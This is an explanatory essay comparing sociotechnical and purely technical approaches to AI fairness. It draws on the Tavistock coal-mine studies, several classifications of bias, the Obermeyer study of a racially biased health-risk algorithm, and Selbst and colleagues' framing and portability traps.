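# Sociotechnical and purely technical approaches to AI fairness and safety

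## What a sociotechnical system is

Research on AI fairness is about whether AI systems disadvantage some groups without good reason. Research on AI safety is about how these systems cause accidents, serve harmful purposes or escape human control. Both fields have two broad approaches. A purely technical approach defines, measures and improves fairness or safety using only the model (the trained program that turns inputs into a prediction, a score or text), its data and its outputs. A sociotechnical approach also considers the people, rules and organisations that make the technology work, and treats them and the technology as one unit, called a sociotechnical system.

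The two approaches can lead to different remedies. Suppose a hospital's model for spotting a dangerous infection misses more cases among one group of patients. A purely technical remedy might be to retrain the model on better records for that group. A researcher taking the sociotechnical approach would also want to know who sees the model's warnings, whether a nurse has time to act on them, and why the records were worse. Most people see some value in both kinds of work, but they disagree about how much of the problem lies in the model, and so about how much fixing it would help.

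The word "sociotechnical" is much older than this disagreement. It comes from British coal mining.

### The coal mines

The Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, began its first coal mining study in 1949. Eric Trist, a founding member who took part in the study, described the industry's troubles in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981). The state had recently nationalised the mines, and the country needed cheap coal for postwar reconstruction. The mines were getting more machinery, but productivity was not keeping pace. Men were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Disputes were frequent even though conditions of employment had improved.

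Before mechanisation, small groups of miners did the whole job of getting coal, with little supervision. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, add that these teams were paid by the weight of coal they dug, so they saw at once how well they were doing and competed with their neighbours. Mechanisation brought "longwall" working, in which a long stretch of coal face went through a fixed cycle over three shifts. One shift cut under the coal with electrical machines and broke it down with explosives, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor, and the third moved the conveyor and roof supports forward. Each man now had one task. Coordination passed from the miners to supervisors, whose methods, by Trist's account, became coercive.

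Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men working in groups that swapped roles and shifts and ran their own affairs, much as miners had done before mechanisation. Better control of the roof had made it possible to work a new seam, the Haighmoor, with shorter faces. The area's general manager had devised the technical layout, and the men had proposed staffing it with these groups. On this seam, absence was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high, while the rest of the pit had the usual troubles. Chen and Metcalf's version leaves out that the miners found the remedy themselves, and instead describes the institute making a diagnosis for a mine owner.

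Haighmoor was still weak evidence. Trist gives no figures for it, and the faces were shorter as well as differently staffed, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the teams. The Coal Board's divisional managers soon stopped the research. They were trying to tighten managerial control, and they maintained that self-governing groups could never work on a longwall. They objected to Trist and Bamforth even mentioning the seam in their 1951 paper on longwall mining.

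A later study in the Durham coalfield tested that belief better. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwalls in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the "conventional" longwall, 38 men worked in separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" longwall, 41 men formed a single team, rotated through tasks and shifts, and split one pay packet equally.

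| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Separately paid groups | 14 | 1 |
| Face time spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Weeks of running before a lost cut | 12 | 65 |

The raw tonnages overstate the composite team's advantage because that team had thicker coal and better haulage. The percentages of potential adjust for both differences and still show the composite team ahead, but by less.

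Pay explains much of what went wrong on the conventional face. The cuttermen earned by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal for the next group to dig out. The fillers, who shovelled, earned by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hinder the pullers, who moved everything forward. The pullers got extra money for clearing coal that the fillers had left behind. Each group could make work for another, and since the colliery paid for it, nobody had much reason to complain. This side work took up 32% of face time, of which only 7 percentage points were unavoidable. The groups had created the other 25 for each other. On the composite face, 42% of possible earnings depended on the whole team's output, and a man who left extra work behind would have to deal with it himself.

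Trist and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only one face with one other, and claim to have established the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size. They expected the best conventional faces to outperform the worst composite ones. The composite men had also chosen their own teammates, which may account for some of the difference. A second comparison, between two composite teams, adds a little more evidence. The teams worked adjacent panels in the same pit with identical equipment and the same pay agreement, but in one team the men mostly kept to a single task while in the other they rotated. The rotating team consistently extracted 2 to 3% more of the available coal. When the work became heavier, single days of absence doubled in the fixed-task team and barely changed in the rotating team.

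Trist concluded that it made no sense to study the machinery and the work group separately. Earlier work at the institute had treated a workplace as a purely social system, but in 1950 he proposed that researchers regard it as a "socio-technical system" made up of people and equipment. Economic performance and job satisfaction depended on how well the two fitted together.

Allsop and Wray found in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that British miners' group autonomy survived successive new machines and changes in payment, and ended only when full automation arrived together with surveillance of the work. If they are right, mechanisation broke up the old teams less thoroughly than the Tavistock account suggests. That would fit Trist's main point, because it means the same kind of machine could coexist with different ways of organising the men.

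### Two traditions and two claims

The idea later developed in two traditions. One was organisation design, where Trist and his successors looked for the best match between equipment and work groups, first in mines and then in textile mills, hospitals and chemical plants. Researchers such as Enid Mumford applied it to the design of office computer systems. Writers in this tradition usually hyphenate "socio-technical", and the early ones used the term quite strictly. Trist's colleague Fred Emery wanted to reserve it for organisations that depend directly on their material equipment for what they produce. A body that exists mainly to maintain values or settle questions of power would not count, even if it owned many machines.

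The term was also taken up in the sociology of technology, where it lost its hyphen. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that social forces shape a technology as it develops. Bijker's best-known case is the bicycle. Which early designs survived depended partly on engineering and partly on social expectations, including arguments about whether women should have the freedom to travel that a bicycle gave them. Sheila Jasanoff later wrote of "sociotechnical imaginaries", the visions of a good technological future that nations share and build into policy. Organisation designers in Trist's tradition want to make a given workplace run better, while sociologists in Bijker's want to know why a technology took the form it did and who had a say in it. Much of the AI literature draws on both traditions without distinguishing them.

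People also use "sociotechnical" to make either a weak or a strong claim. The weak claim, which Chen and Metcalf call a truism, is that technology and society affect each other. The strong claim is that neither the technology nor its social setting can explain a system's outcomes alone.

The coal studies bear directly on the strong claim. If the cutting machinery had determined output, the two Durham faces should have performed about equally well against their potential. Managers nevertheless tended to think that the machinery did determine output. When self-governing teams in the East Midlands did well with a new cutting machine, a new divisional chairman treated the project as a trial of the machine, judged another model more promising, and let the project lapse. The social side does not explain everything either. Haighmoor needed better roof control before anyone could reorganise the work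 there. Trist reports that at the Glacier Metal Company, another Tavistock site, enlightened personnel policies did nothing to close the divide between managers and the shop floor, because the jobs themselves stayed the same.

Chen and Metcalf go further and call technology and society "inextricable". The Durham study supports a weaker claim, that the outcome depends on the combination of the two. Its researchers could describe the equipment separately and compare different teams using nearly the same equipment, which would have been impossible if technology and society were inseparable. Chen and Metcalf seem to accept the weaker claim in practice. They regard technical analysis as necessary for finding out whether code works or a product meets its specification, and they think sociotechnical analysis matters most once a system is in use. One of their examples is Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning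 tool that helps staff at Duke University Hospital identify sepsis, an often deadly condition. Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed that its designers, who had planned around the authority of physicians, had overlooked the nurses and technicians who did most of the work of using the tool and interpreting its output.

Chen and Metcalf complain that in AI policy the word "sociotechnical" has spread faster than the idea. In documents from roughly 2022 to 2024, they found governments using it without a definition, or defining it as little more than the interaction of technology and society. AI companies applied it to many kinds of research. Chen and Metcalf suspect that some technologists used it to dismiss social difficulties as somebody else's job, which is close to the opposite of what Trist meant. They insist that the word refers to an empirical method of observing how a technology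 operates in its surroundings and explaining the results by reference to both. They reject its use as a synonym for "messy", "ethical" or "woke", or as a label for everything "too hard to do".

They then add that the method widens responsibility, so that developers must answer for what happens after they release a product. That claim does not follow from the method alone. Researchers can find that a hospital's staffing changed the effect of a tool and still disagree about whether the developer, the hospital or the regulator should have done something about it.

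### From the model to the system around it

Suppose an employer uses software to sort job applications. The *model* is the part that turns the text of a CV into a score. The *deployed AI system* is the working product, which combines the model with the program that extracts text from uploaded files, the cut-off that separates recommended applicants from the rest, and the screen on which recruiters see the result. The *sociotechnical system* also includes the recruiters, the time they have for each application, the managers who judged earlier employees, the wording of the advertisement that determined who applied, and the employment law the employer must obey.

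A fault can occur at any of these levels. The model may score equally good CVs differently. The model may work well but the file reader may garble CVs with an unusual layout, so that good applicants get bad scores. Or all the software may work as intended, but hurried recruiters never look past the first screen, so the order of the list, which its designers meant as a suggestion, determines whom they consider. Two employers can buy the same product and treat applicants quite differently. In 2019 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and several co-authors applied this thinking to research on algorithmic fairness, and safety engineers have long used a similar approach to explain accidents.

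### Labels, thresholds and errors

Models of this kind learn from past cases. Each case has a *label*, the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. For the CV tool, the label might be whether a manager rated an employee as satisfactory after a year. The employer cares about how well the person did the job, but that is hard to measure, so the rating serves as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The model gives each new applicant a score. The employer picks a *threshold*, and the system flags everyone who scores at or above it for an interview. A higher threshold flags fewer applicants, which usually means fewer wrong flags but more good applicants missed. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here the share of applicants who would do the job well.

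Suppose that 200 people apply and that, by some miracle, we know which of them are suited to the job. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged for interview | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the job | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Not suited | 28 | 112 | 140 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The base rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The *selection rate*, the share of all applicants whom the system flags, is 70 out of 200, or 35%. Of the 70 flags, 42 are correct and 28 are wrong.

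Two common error rates count those 28 wrong flags, and they are easy to confuse. The *false positive rate* is the share of unsuited people who were flagged, 28 out of 140, or 20%. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged people who were unsuited, 28 out of 70, or 40%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first rate, while a recruiter using the same tool could truthfully complain about the second.

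The false discovery rate is also easier to check than the false positive rate. An employer could estimate it by hiring the flagged applicants and waiting a year. The false positive rate depends as well on the 112 unsuited people who were not flagged, and an employer who doesn't hire them won't learn that they were unsuited.

How much an error matters depends on what a flag leads to. In hiring, a false positive means that the company holds an unnecessary interview and may make a bad appointment. The 18 suited applicants whom the system passed over have more to complain about. If a welfare office used flags to open fraud investigations, a false positive would put an innocent person under investigation.

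## What "bias" means and where it enters

If an employer's hiring tool passes over qualified women more often than qualified men, that is a disparity, and anyone with the right records can measure it. Calling it "bias" makes a further claim, and people use the word in different ways. Statisticians mean a systematic error, which pushes results in the same direction each time and so does not average out. American courts look for people treated worse because of a trait such as race or sex, or for a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harms one group. Other people use the word for stereotypes in a chatbot's answers, or for political opinions they dislike.

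Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that these things do not share a single cause or remedy, and that nobody can call a result biased without a baseline to compare it with. That baseline could be equal treatment, need, merit or repair for past wrongs. A hospital that allocates extra care by need will give it to more patients from a sicker group, which a critic who expected equal shares would call biased.

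Researchers have tried to tidy this up by sorting biases into types, but they disagree about what to sort by.

### Four classifications

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an early and still popular classification of bias in computer systems in 1996. They counted a system as biased only if it discriminated both systematically and unfairly, which excludes random glitches. *Preexisting* bias comes from institutions or people's attitudes and predates the system. *Technical* bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from design decisions, including the decision to turn something human and vague into a number. One of their examples is an airline booking system that cannot fit every flight on one screen. Travel agents seldom look past the first screen, so the rule for ranking flights determines which airlines get the business. *Emergent* bias appears only when people use the system,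 for instance because its users differ from those the designers planned for, so a program can become biased without any change to its code.

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sorts biases by the stage of development at which they enter. The 2021 version has seven sources.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The data describe the world correctly, but the world itself is the problem | A language model learns from news text to associate "nurse" with women |
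| Representation | The training data contain too few people or things of some kind | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a popular image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
| Measurement | A proxy fits some groups worse than others | Managers inspect one factory more often, so it records more mistakes |
| Aggregation | Developers build one model for groups that need different ones | A general-purpose tool mistakes a local rapper's lyrics for threats in Chicago teenagers' posts |
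| Learning | The training method gives up accuracy on rarer cases | Engineers shrink a model, and it keeps what it learned about common cases |
| Evaluation | The test data leave people out | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks |
| Deployment | People use the model for something it was not built for | A judge uses a score for the risk of reoffending to set the length of a sentence |

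This scheme's main advantage is that it connects each source of bias to the remedies that might work. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The model improves after she adds more women's records to the data and retrains it. A colleague's hiring model, trained on human ratings of candidates, seldom recommends women. He also collects more examples of women, but the model's recommendations don't change.

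Let Y stand for how good a candidate really is and Y′ for the rating in the records. A measuring process, *t*, turns Y into Y′, and a sampling process, *s*, determines whose records reach the developer. Collecting more women's records changes *s* but not *t*. If the raters undervalue women, the fault is in *t*, and the new records will have it too. The heart attack model, by contrast, had good enough labels, so the researcher only needed more of them.

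*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides bias into three categories: systemic, statistical and computational, and human. *Systemic* bias comes from institutions whose procedures favour some social groups over others. It can occur without prejudice, when the majority follows existing rules. *Statistical and computational* bias includes errors such as unrepresentative samples and mathematics too simple for the problem. *Human* bias consists of mental habits, such as trusting a computer's recommendation too readily, and affects both the people who build a system and those who use it.

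This classification puts institutions in a separate category. Schwartz and colleagues think organisations overlook institutional sources of bias and default to technical fixes. But the categories overlap. They find systemic bias in datasets as well as in institutional practices, and they list "measurement" as a statistical bias, although biased measurements often result from a person's prejudice or a bad procedure.

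In a 2021 review of algorithmic fairness, Shira Mitchell and several co-authors use only two categories of bias. *Statistical* bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is. *Societal* bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it should and could be. Better data collection can reduce statistical bias but not societal bias, which nobody can even identify without some view of how things ought to be. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition also depends on such a view, since it requires the discrimination to be unfair. Mitchell and her co-authors separate the bias that depends on such a view from statistical bias, which does not.

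### One hiring tool, four diagnoses

Suppose women fare worse when the company uses the CV tool, which its developers trained on managers' ratings of past employees. The managers may have underrated women who worked just as well as men. Or perhaps the ratings were accurate, but the company had given women less training, so they performed worse in their first year. It's also possible that the scores are fine and recruiters overrule them more often when the applicant is a woman.

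| | Managers underrate women | Women got less training | Recruiters overrule the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Preexisting | Preexisting | Emergent, if it counts at all |
| Suresh and Guttag | Measurement | Historical | Deployment |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Human, systemic or statistical | Systemic | Human |
| Mitchell and co-authors | Statistical | Societal | No clear place |

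The four classifications more or less agree about the case in which women got less training, because the problem is in society and the data record it accurately. They disagree about the case in which managers underrate women. Friedman and Nissenbaum would call this preexisting bias, because the managers' attitudes are older than the software. Mitchell and her co-authors would call it statistical, because the ratings misdescribe the world as it is. In the NIST scheme it could be human bias if individual managers are prejudiced, systemic bias if the company's appraisal form favours men, and statistical bias because the measurement is faulty. So two experts who call the tool's bias social and statistical may agree on every fact and differ only in whether they classify bias by its origin, as Friedman and Nissenbaum do, or by what the data fail to match, as Mitchell and her co-authors do.

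If managers underrate women, the employer needs a better measure of performance, and a model trained on that measure should treat women more fairly. If women got less training, a better measure would confirm the ratings. The employer could then train its staff properly. It could also deliberately over- or under-sample some records, which Suresh and Guttag suggest may help with historical bias. But the employer would then be training the model on data it knows misrepresents the workforce, in the hope of a fairer result.

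Underrating and undertraining both appear in the company's records as lower ratings for women. Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, a comment for *Nature*, that many different causal stories can produce the same dataset, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge. Here the employer might ask outsiders to judge samples of work without knowing who did them. Even a bias that Mitchell and her co-authors would call statistical may therefore be impossible to diagnose from the model and its data alone.

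### Origin, bearer and remedy

The four classifications mostly concern where bias comes from. The slogan "bias is systemic, not model-level" usually means more than that. It may be a claim about *origin*, that institutions produce the disparity. It may be a claim about the *bearer* of unfairness, that "unfair" properly describes the whole arrangement of people, rules and software, and that a model by itself is neither fair nor unfair. Or it may be a claim about *remedy*, that institutions are the right place to intervene. Each of these claims can be true when the other two are false, but writers often argue for the claim about origin and then assume the claim about remedy.

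In the heart attack example, the hospital might have few records of women because its doctors have long sent fewer women for cardiac tests. The disparity would then have an institutional origin. But a patient would complain that the model misses heart attacks like hers, which can be measured from its outputs. Adding records of women and retraining the model fixes this. The doctors' habits explain the problem, but it should be fixed in the data and the model, much as doctors treat inherited short-sightedness with glasses.

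Sometimes only the bearer of the bias is systemic. Suppose nearly every employer in a city buys the same CV tool, and by an accident of training it marks down anyone who lists their oldest job first. One employer with this quirk would do little harm, because a rejected applicant could apply elsewhere. When all of them share it, she cannot find work anywhere, and the unfairness belongs to the city's job market as a whole. The quirk matters because so many employers use the same vendor's tool, but it came from training, and the vendor can remove it by retraining.

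The shrunken models in the list above are an example of how bias can have a systemic remedy without a systemic origin. Engineers compress a model so that it will run on a phone, and the smaller model does worse on rarer cases. Suppose a clinic uses it to check moles and finds that it makes more mistakes on dark skin. An engineering decision caused this, and the unfairness is in the model's error rates. If the manufacturer needs a year to produce something better, the clinic's best course may be to change its own procedure, leaving the model as it is, and send patients with dark skin straight to a dermatologist.

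Sometimes no change to a model's averages would be enough to remove bias. Schwartz and colleagues warn that an employer can remove the gap in average test results between disabled and other applicants but still screen out a person whose disability prevents them from taking the test properly. US law may require the employer to change the procedure for that person.

These claims also require different evidence. A claim about origin requires showing what caused a disparity. A claim about the bearer of unfairness is partly moral, because it depends on who owes what to whom. A claim about remedy depends on practical matters such as cost, speed, and who has the power to change what. Evidence of an unjust history can therefore establish the origin of a disparity without determining how to remedy it.

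### The health-risk algorithm

The best-known test of these distinctions comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

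*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest. Outside researchers can usually only guess how a commercial model works, but this team had its inputs, scores and training objective, as well as the patients' later medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored each patient on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For those above the 55th, the software alerted their doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

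The study's test was to compare Black and white patients with the same score and see whether they were equally ill. If H is a patient's health and R the risk score, an unbiased score in this sense satisfies

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white],

where E means the average. The software failed the test. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of about 26%.

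Comparing selection rates alone would have missed this disparity, because the software seemed to favour Black patients by that measure. They made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so they were roughly one and a half times as likely as white patients to get a place, but they were also much sicker. To estimate how many would qualify without the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on measuring need by the number of chronic illnesses, which gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure.

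The disparity came from the label, which was each patient's future cost. The software predicted this cost about equally well for both groups, but hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care.

In the study's sample, Black patients had higher average costs than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but lower costs relative to illness. They had 1.9 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 1.2, which works out, very crudely, at about $4,400 per illness against $6,300. Accounts of the study often simplify this point. Kusner and Loftus, for example, write that Black patients' costs have historically been lower. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94) and nearly twice as many emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19), as one would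 expect if they had more trouble getting routine care, although the averages cannot prove it.

### The gap between a concept and its measure

Choosing cost as the label was a mistake about measurement, and social scientists have a well-developed vocabulary for such mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought that vocabulary into AI research in *Measurement and Fairness*. A *construct* is something nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's need for care, a worker's ability or a borrower's creditworthiness. When developers choose a proxy for a construct, they make assumptions about how the two are related.

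A measure has *construct reliability* if it gives consistent answers, and *construct validity* if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Health spending is very reliable, since two accountants with the same bills should arrive at the same total. Its validity as a measure of need is much weaker, and the study's central finding is that the same spending indicates more illness in a Black patient than in a white one. A model can therefore predict its label accurately for both groups and still treat one of them badly.

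Cost was the second of two substitutions. The programme exists to help the patients who would *benefit* most from extra care. Predicting benefit is hard because it means estimating how each patient would do with and without the programme, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest *need* will benefit most. Developers then used *cost* to represent need. The study exposed the problem with using cost to represent need, but it did not test the assumption that the neediest benefit most. Some very sick patients may be too ill for an extra nurse to help them much.

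Illness counts depend on diagnosis, and Suresh and Guttag note that doctors misdiagnose or underdiagnose some groups more than others, so being diagnosed with a condition is an imperfect proxy for having it. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap would be larger than 4.8 against 3.8, and a model trained on diagnoses would inherit some of the error. The team also used laboratory results, which agree with the diagnoses. Across the whole sample, Black patients had higher average blood pressure and higher HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar.

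Jacobs and Wallach apply the same reasoning to fairness, which is also a contested construct. Equal selection rates, for instance, are one measure of fairness and may be a poor one. With the hospital software, a selection-rate check would have pointed in the wrong direction. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI agents, summarizes Jacobs and Wallach as finding that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated targets. It adds that the problem has still received limited attention from people who evaluate AI.

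### Changing the label

The researchers took their results to the software's manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients and then worked with the team on a replacement for cost. They settled on a label combining predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic illnesses.

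The new label removed most of the bias, measured as how much more chronic illness Black patients had than white patients with the same score. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports a reduction of 84%, and Chicago Booth reports 86%. Both numbers come from running a new model on existing records. They are strong evidence about whom the software would select, but they cannot show whether the newly selected patients would become healthier.

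### Why both sides cite the study

People who want to correct models and people who want to change institutions both treat this study as support. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, calls the use of cost "a flawed design choice", which suggests that a better choice would solve the problem. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, discuss the same software alongside the Challenger explosion and the 2008 financial crisis, as a case of an organisation failing to see a risk. They trace the disparity to structural inequality in the United States and add that the developers worried about bias but did not notice what their proxy obscured.

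These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Baumann's mostly concerns the remedy for the disparity and Kroll's its origin. The disparity arose from both unequal access to care and the developers' decision to use cost as a measure of need. If Black and white patients had had equal access, cost would have been a tolerable measure for both. If the developers had chosen a good measure of illness, unequal access would have affected the scores much less. Output on the Durham coal faces similarly depended on both the machinery and the organisation of the men.

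The study also makes it hard to call the model itself unfair. An insurer could use the same scores to set aside money for next year's bills, and few people would object, because the scores predict bills well. The unfairness arose when health systems used predicted bills to decide who should get extra care. On this view, the unfairness belongs to the *use* of the model, which is broader than the model itself but much narrower than the American health system.

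The remedy was technical, so in this case the people who want to correct models have the stronger argument. The software could choose patients more fairly without a reform of American health care. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, has since argued more broadly that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people.

Diagnosing the fault required knowledge of the health system around the software, even though repairing it did not. An auditor who examined only the model, its training data and its outputs would have found accurate cost predictions for both groups and a selection rate that favoured Black patients. Finding the fault meant knowing that spending does not always reflect illness, suspecting that the mismatch differs by race, and linking the scores to medical records to check.

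The new label also does not change unequal access to care. Black patients who miss the cut-off can still expect less care than white patients with the same illnesses. Kusner and Loftus warn that in some settings an algorithmic solution "would paper over a system that needs fundamental change". They suggest being suspicious when a trait such as ethnicity affects nearly every variable in the data, or when people have changed their behaviour to get around earlier corrections. Their example is predictive policing, where they think many of the ethical objections would remain even if the model were more accurate. The hospital software is an easier case because almost everyone agrees that sicker patients should come first, and the dispute was only about how to identify them.

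## Five errors of leaving out the social context

An auditor who examined only the hospital software's inputs and outputs would have been following standard practice in computer science. Students learn early to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore both its inner workings and its surroundings, a practice called *abstraction*. A programmer can use a routine that squares numbers without knowing how it works, and whoever wrote the routine can ignore what the squares are for.

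*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice. Most earlier research on fair machine learning had treated fairness as something to build into a model, much like accuracy. But a hiring model or a risk score is only a tool within a larger system, so in the paper's view it is a category error to call the tool fair apart from that system.

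This is the strongest form of the claim about what can be unfair, and it is probably too strong. As the heart attack example showed, a patient can reasonably complain about the model itself. But most of the argument depends only on the weaker claim that a model's measured properties are not enough to determine whether the decisions people make with it are fair.

### Three frames

Selbst and colleagues describe three frames, which are different boundaries around what is being studied. Their running example is pretrial risk assessment. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant, require bail or keep them in jail until trial. In many places the judge first sees a score for how likely the defendant is to miss a court date, and sometimes to commit another crime before trial.

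| Frame | What it includes | A question about the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The model | Does it predict missed court dates accurately for new defendants? |
| Data | The model, its data and its labels | Does it wrongly rate more Black than white defendants as high risk? |
| Sociotechnical | The people and institutions as well | Does the court jail more Black than white defendants without good reason? |

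Researchers can't define fairness within the algorithmic frame, because the data and labels are given and the only goal is to match them. Researchers in fair machine learning mostly use the data frame, where they can examine the labels and compare groups. Selbst and colleagues think this is progress but still leaves out the people who act on the scores. They name five "traps" that researchers fall into as a result.

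### The framing trap

The *framing trap* is a failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. The vendor of a risk tool can make promises only about the tool's scores, but people want fairness in the court's decisions about release, bail and detention.

A hypothetical example shows how much a tool's recommendations can differ from a court's decisions. A vendor promises that if a court uses its cut-off, the shares of defendants detained in two groups will differ by at most 5 percentage points. Each group has 1,000 defendants. The tool flags 300 people in group A and 280 in group B for detention. The gap between these shares is 2 points, so the vendor seems likely to keep its promise. Four judges then use the tool in different ways.

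| What the judge does | A detained | B detained | Gap | Agrees with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 300 | 280 | 2.0 points | 100% |
| Releases 20% of flagged defendants and detains 10% of the others, in both groups | 310 | 296 | 1.4 points | 87% |
| Uses a lower cut-off for everyone | 500 | 400 | 10.0 points | 84% |
| Releases 10% of flagged defendants in A and 30% in B; detains 10% of the others in A and 5% in B | 340 | 232 | 10.8 points | 89% |

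The guarantee still holds if the judge departs from the tool at the same rates in both groups. If the tool flags a share *q* of a group, and the judge detains a share *f* of the flagged defendants and a share *d* of the others, she detains *fq* + *d*(1 − *q*) of the group. When *f* and *d* are the same for both groups, the gap between their detention rates is (*f* − *d*) times the gap between their flag rates, so it cannot be larger.

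The guarantee fails in the last two rows. The judge with the lower cut-off treats everyone alike, but the vendor promised nothing about that cut-off, and more people in group A have middling scores. The last judge departs from the tool unevenly, and her gap is more than twice what the vendor promised, even though she agrees with the tool more often than the even-handed judge does. A court that checked only how often its judges followed the tool would worry about the even-handed judge instead. The guarantee on the scores therefore does not give even the worst case, and uneven departures could also correct a tool that was biased to begin with.

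Both people and combinations of software components can cause this problem. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, a paper on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) write that "fairness does not compose", meaning that a system can be unfair even if each of its components is fair. Suppose an employer uses two automated tests, each of which passes half the men and half the women, and interviews only people who pass both. If the same men pass both tests, but women's results on one are unrelated to their results on the other, the employer interviews 50% of the men and 25% of the women.

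Selbst and colleagues borrow a remedy for each trap from the sociology of technology. For this one, they use what the sociologist John Law called "heterogeneous engineering", which means planning the human and technical parts of a system together. A mobile phone needs network operators, regulators and standards bodies as well as a battery and an antenna, and a company that designed one without knowing about data plans would struggle to sell it. For a risk tool, this would mean studying how judges use the scores and then testing whether the judges' detention decisions are fair.

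### The portability trap

Programmers admire code that works anywhere, and machine learning makes such code easy to write. In code, predicting who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee is the same task of sorting cases into two classes. Researchers have therefore written fairness methods that can be applied to any classifier. The *portability trap* is the failure to see that a solution moved from one social setting to another may mislead or do harm there. Each method relies on assumptions, such as that the data are accurate or that the groups are alike in the relevant respects, and these may be true of lending in one city but not of bail in another.

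The remedy comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that failed when a development project sent them to West Africa. The French engineers who designed them had not considered how villagers would share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity. Akrich called a designer's built-in expectations about use a "script". Selbst and colleagues want developers to write their scripts down, stating what the code is for and where it may not work. They also claim that moving software to a new setting will *always* disrupt the script.

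That is an overstatement. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that some kinds of fairness do carry over to new settings under certain conditions. Suppose the CV tool described earlier flags 70% of suited applicants and 20% of unsuited ones, among men and women alike. In one city, 30% of each group are suited to the job, so the tool selects 35% of the men and 35% of the women. The employer then opens an office in a second city, where 30% of the male applicants but 50% of the female applicants are suited. The error rates are still equal, but the tool now selects 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% of the women and still 35% of the men. Flagged women are now also more likely to be suited than flagged men, at 78% compared with 60%.

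If only the base rates change, equal error rates stay equal, but equal selection rates do so only if the tool is useless or the base rates happen to change in a particular proportion. An employer who expects to use a tool in many places therefore has a reason to prefer equal error rates.

The proof assumes that suited women in the second city have the same kinds of CV as suited women in the first, and likewise for every other group. It also assumes that "suited" means the same thing in both offices. Selbst and colleagues, who anticipated this sort of result, accept that statistical methods can partly adapt a model to a new place, but object that these methods reduce a social setting to a change in the distribution of features and labels. Asiaee and Aryan's theorem covers one such change, and does not apply to a city where managers judge people by a different standard.

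*Retiring Adult* (2021) used US census data to test whether models that are fair in one setting remain fair in others. It trained models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, adjusted them so that white and Black people in one state got a positive prediction equally often, and tested them in the other states. The results were unpredictable, and a model that met the criterion in its original state could fail it in another. The adjustment reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others. Time mattered much less than place. A national model that met the criterion on 2014 data still met it on data from each year up to 2018.

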